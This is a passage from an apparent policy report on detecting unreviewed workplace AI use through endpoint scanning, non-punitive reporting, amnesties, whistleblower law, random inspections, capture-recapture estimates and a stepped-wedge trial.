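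A ban is much easier to justify when a use has no acceptable form to supervise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems meant to create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also bans systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies from December 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Some people will break it in private, but secrecy doesn't obviously make each image more harmful to the person in it, and companies can no longer lawfully sell these tools to everyone else. Ordinary image generators with proper safeguards remain legal, so people with a lawful purpose have no need to hide what they are doing.

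A ban can also be right when a single failure would be catastrophic and monitoring would reveal it too late for anyone to prevent the damage. For example, an organisation might ban an AI agent from controlling a dangerous chemical process, even if it expects a few engineers to experiment in secret. It could still let the agent suggest settings for an engineer to check.

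## Finding the use that review does not see

An organisation that speeds up review or supplies a better AI tool can easily count the people who take the approved route. To learn whether fewer people are avoiding review, it has to look for AI uses that nobody submitted. It can scan computers, invite people to come forward, inspect departments at random, or compare two incomplete lists of uses to estimate how many are on neither.

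### Scanning work computers

An AI agent can be harder to find than a chatbot on a website, because it may be a short script with no product name or installer. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes an open-source Windows program that looks for such agents on work computers.

An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many ordinary programs, such as those that download and install software. The paper uses the term "behavioural twin" for a program that acts exactly like an agent but connects to a service unrelated to AI. Because behaviour alone can't separate the two, the detector also checks whether the program is connected to a known AI service, using a list of 184 entries. It looks for 39 known tools as well, in places such as the list of installed software and the computer's record of recently used programs. When it finds an unapproved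 tool, it shows the user a notice with a link to the employer's AI policy, which the user must acknowledge, but it doesn't block the tool.

The researchers tested the detector five times on one laptop, with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. The detector found each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it found two of them in only three of the five, and it never flagged a harmless workload. Two simple rules that relied on behaviour alone found nine and ten of the agents, and each wrongly flagged four of the harmless workloads. The detector found 11 agents when it ran with administrator rights, even though these should let it see more.

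These counts are too small to establish error rates. At 95% confidence, finding 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and no false alarms out of nine is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as about a third. The researchers had also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on some of these cases, so those cases were no longer a fair test.

The scans in the main test came within seconds of each agent starting, which made detection easier. When the researchers scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked on and off, they detected it 15 times. Suppose 100 of an employer's 1,000 computers run an agent like that, and a scan wrongly flags 5% of the others. One scan would flag about 38 computers correctly and 45 wrongly. Repeated scans would find more of the agents but would also keep interrupting people who had done nothing wrong.

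The detector covers only Windows computers that the employer manages. It can't detect a chatbot on a doctor's own phone or an agent that runs entirely on a provider's servers, so a fall in detected use doesn't prove that staff have stopped using AI. An employer could ask to install a detector on private phones, but it would be monitoring devices that hold people's family photos and medical messages.

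Scanning intrudes on privacy even on work computers. The program never reads prompts or files, but its hourly record of active tools shows when each person works with AI. Under EU data protection law, the employer needs a legal basis for collecting this record and must tell staff. An employee's click on the notice doesn't count as consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. The paper advises employers to assume that they also need a formal assessment of the effect on privacy. French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the works council first.

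### Reporting without punishment

People can describe uses that no scanner would find, if they aren't afraid to. American aviation has the most developed system for this. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

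The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying for a confidential reporting system and asking NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish people "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976.

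A pilot who reports breaking a rule gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
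- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the event, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone, though it can act on evidence from elsewhere. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it without keeping a copy, so the pilot can later prove that they reported in time. Reports of crimes and accidents aren't protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with names included.

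The system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. NASA says it contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from distracting activities at critical moments. It is much harder to say how many lives the system has saved, since aircraft and training have also improved over those 50 years, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

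The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. When the figures in a related aviation programme fell in 2025, the organisation behind them said safety might have improved, but warned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025). An employer that receives fewer reports of unapproved AI each month likewise can't tell from the count alone whether the risk has fallen or staff are reporting less of it.

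### Amnesties for unapproved AI

Some employers offer a similar bargain for a limited time. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* proposes a month in which staff can disclose unapproved AI use without blame, and Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* describes companies adopting such programmes. Staff are plausibly more willing to disclose when they don't expect blame, but we can't infer from that how much hidden use an amnesty would uncover.

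An employer can't simply copy the aviation rules, because they protect only people who broke a rule by accident. Someone who reads the AI policy and then pastes a report into a personal chatbot account is breaking it deliberately. An amnesty that excluded deliberate acts would miss much of the use the employer wants to learn about. If the amnesty covers them, it needs a closing date, or people could ignore the rules and declare their use whenever they seemed likely to be caught.

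Freedom from punishment may not be enough either. In the earlier route-choice example, a hidden use was worth 100 to its owner, or 75 after subtracting the expected penalty. Suppose the owner can declare it safely but has only an even chance of being allowed to continue. Declaring is then worth 50, so the owner does better by saying nothing. Declaring would be the better choice only if the chance of keeping the tool were above 75%. An amnesty is therefore more likely to work when the employer can offer an approved version of the tool.

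The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* notes that some people may hide AI use because they consider it cheating, or don't want to seem lazy or less capable. Since discipline isn't their concern, an anonymous survey suits them better than an amnesty that requires a name. Neither method finds AI that people don't know they are using, such as a feature a supplier has added to approved software.

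### Incident reports and whistleblowers at AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that require developers to report some incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer that has to report a critical safety incident must say whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days. The public can also report incidents confidentially through the state's online portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. California will start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

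The aviation system collects near misses, but most of the incidents California's law covers have already caused harm. The law would usually not cover an AI incident comparable to the flight that narrowly missed the mountain. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California should ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In September 2026, the state's governor ordered officials to recommend, by mid-November, ways to expand incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

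Employees may know about incidents that their company hasn't reported. SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who tells the authorities about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law by the company. It also protects employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly updates to the board.

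The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps. The law doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause a billion dollars in damage. An employee would have trouble estimating that in advance, and might keep quiet if unsure. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue.

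In August 2026, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help to people in his position, because the risks they wanted to discuss weren't illegal.

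These protections cover people at AI developers. A recruiter at another company who reports that colleagues are ranking applicants with an unapproved chatbot has to rely on general employment law, which in California protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports that someone broke company policy.

### Random checks on the whole organisation

Auditing submitted files, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, only tests whether what someone has already reported is accurate. To find unreported uses, inspectors have to choose departments at random from a complete list of the organisation, such as the payroll, and include those that reported no AI. New York's Department of Buildings would have been one of these, since it said it used no AI while its facade inspectors were allowed to use it.

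Inspectors could read a department's supplier invoices, ask staff to show how they did a recent piece of work, and ask what contractors use. Suppose 80 of an organisation's 200 departments reported no AI use, and inspectors visit 20 of those 80 and find AI use in five. The best estimate is that a quarter of the 80, or 20 departments, have unreported use. With so few visits, the true number could plausibly be between about 9 and 37.

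Finding no unreported use would also leave some doubt. If nine of the 80 departments had unreported use, a random sample of 20 would still miss all nine about 6% of the time. Inspectors also miss some of the use in front of them, and if they recognise it in only half of the departments that have it, the estimate of 20 departments should be 40.

The organisation can visit risky departments more often and still get a fair estimate, as long as it knows each department's chance of selection. If inspectors visit half of a hospital's wards and a tenth of its offices, each ward where they find hidden use counts as two in the estimate, and each office counts as ten.

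Random checks can also discourage people from avoiding review. If inspectors visit a tenth of departments each year and find half of the hidden use there, they add about five percentage points to a user's chance of being caught. In the earlier example, a rise from 5% to 10% made review the better choice. But people who expect punishment will show inspectors less, which makes the estimate of hidden use less accurate. An organisation that mainly wants a reliable count could promise not to discipline anyone for what inspectors find in the first round of visits, then enforce the rules in later rounds.

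### Estimating what two lists have missed

An organisation with two separate ways of finding AI tools can estimate how many it has by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and let them go, then make a second catch and see how many of those fish carry a mark.

Suppose network logs reveal 120 AI tools and an anonymous survey reveals 80, with 40 tools appearing in both. The logs therefore caught half of the tools that the survey found. If they also caught half of all the tools in use, the total is twice 120, or 240. The general formula is

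estimated total = (tools in logs × tools in survey) / tools in both = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the logs | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Not in the logs | 40 | 80 (estimated) | 120 (estimated) |
| Total | 80 | 160 (estimated) | 240 (estimated) |

Together, the two sources found 160 different tools, so the estimated total of 240 includes 80 that neither found. If the organisation's register lists 90 tools, it covers 37.5% of the estimated total. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 200 to 280 because of chance alone, so the register's coverage could be anywhere from about 32% to 45%.

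The main assumption is that the two sources are independent, meaning that a tool in the survey is no more likely than any other to be in the logs. But a popular chatbot is likely to appear in both, while a script that one analyst runs once a month may appear in neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimated total comes out too low.

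The error can be large. Suppose there are actually 300 tools, of which 100 are popular and 200 obscure. The logs catch 80% of the popular tools and 20% of the obscure ones, which makes 120. The survey catches 60% and 10%, which makes 80. On average, 48 popular tools and four obscure ones appear in both. The formula then gives 120 × 80 / 52, or about 185 tools, so a register of 90 seems to cover almost half of the tools when it covers only 30% of the actual 300.

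Estimating the two groups separately would solve the problem here. It gives 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 popular tools and 40 × 20 / 4 = 200 obscure ones. But the organisation has to know which tools are popular, and an estimate based on an overlap of four is very uncertain.

Other faults push the estimate up. If the logs mostly catch tools on work computers and the survey mostly reveals tools on phones, few tools will appear in both. Matches are also missed if staff write "Copilot" in the survey and the logs record a web address that nobody links to it. With an overlap of only 20, the estimated total would be 480. The logs and the survey should also cover the same month, or a newly adopted tool may appear in only one of them.

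Random inspections can serve as a third source. If the estimate of 240 is right, the logs and survey together found two thirds of all tools, so if inspectors find 30 tools, about 20 should be on at least one of the two lists. If only 12 are, the lists cover about 40% of tools, and the total is nearer 400. Even that may be too low, since inspectors also notice popular tools more easily.

Capture-recapture estimates how many tools are missing from both sources, but not how dangerous they are. One of the 80 might be a spelling checker, and another might be setting drug doses.

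### Testing whether review moves AI use

None of these methods shows why a use is hidden. *Detecting Shadow AI* proposes running its detector without the notices for a few weeks, after the employer has informed and consulted staff, to measure how common unapproved agents are. That would be valuable, but a single measurement can't distinguish uses displaced by review from those that were never under review. To tell them apart, an organisation would have to introduce review in different places at different times, in random order.

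Suppose a company with 40 clinics plans to review all AI uses. Staff use both a company-supplied tool and personal accounts. For six months, researchers measure both kinds of use, and any harm, in every clinic. The company then starts review in ten randomly chosen clinics every three months until all 40 have it, a design medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. The clinics still waiting show what would have happened without review, including any general growth in AI use.

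The table gives invented results for the first three months of review.

| Average uses per clinic | Before the trial's first review | Later, in waiting clinics | Later, in clinics with review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supplied tool | 60 | 66 | 45 |
| Personal accounts | 40 | 44 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 97 |

Use on personal accounts rose by 12 in clinics with review and by four in clinics still waiting for it, so review added about eight such uses. Review removed 21 uses from the supplied tool, which means about 13 stopped or never began. The displacement share is eight out of 66, or about 12%. Comparing the same clinics before and after review would have given 20%.

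The researchers have to measure use in the same way in every clinic, starting before any review does, with scans, anonymous surveys and random visits. To measure harm, doctors who don't know which clinics have started review could check a random sample of patient records for errors. Reported incidents aren't a reliable measure, because review may prompt people to report more of them. The researchers would learn little about rare disasters from the trial, since 40 clinics might not have a single one.

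The clinics should also be far enough apart that staff don't share accounts or pass work to each other, because Gibson's warning about activity moving into the comparison group applies here too. Staff who know their clinic's turn is coming may rush to start new uses beforehand, so the company should tell each clinic its date as late as it reasonably can.

The researchers should write down in advance which results would count against the claim. The weak form of the claim is that records exaggerate how much review reduces risk. It fails in this trial if personal use grows no faster with review than without it, and harm falls by as much in the sampled records as in the uses that the company reviews. The strong form is that review increases total risk. It fails if overall harm falls, even if many uses have moved. A result consistent with a displacement share anywhere from zero to 30% would settle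 neither question, and the company would need more clinics or more time.

The trial could also test whether people avoid review because their uses are hard to assess. Before it starts, independent reviewers would rate how difficult each known use would be to approve. If difficult uses move to personal accounts much more often than easy ones, that supports the idea that review drives away uses that are hard to check. If both kinds move at the same rate, staff are probably reacting to the paperwork in general, and making difficult uses easier to assess would not bring many of them back.
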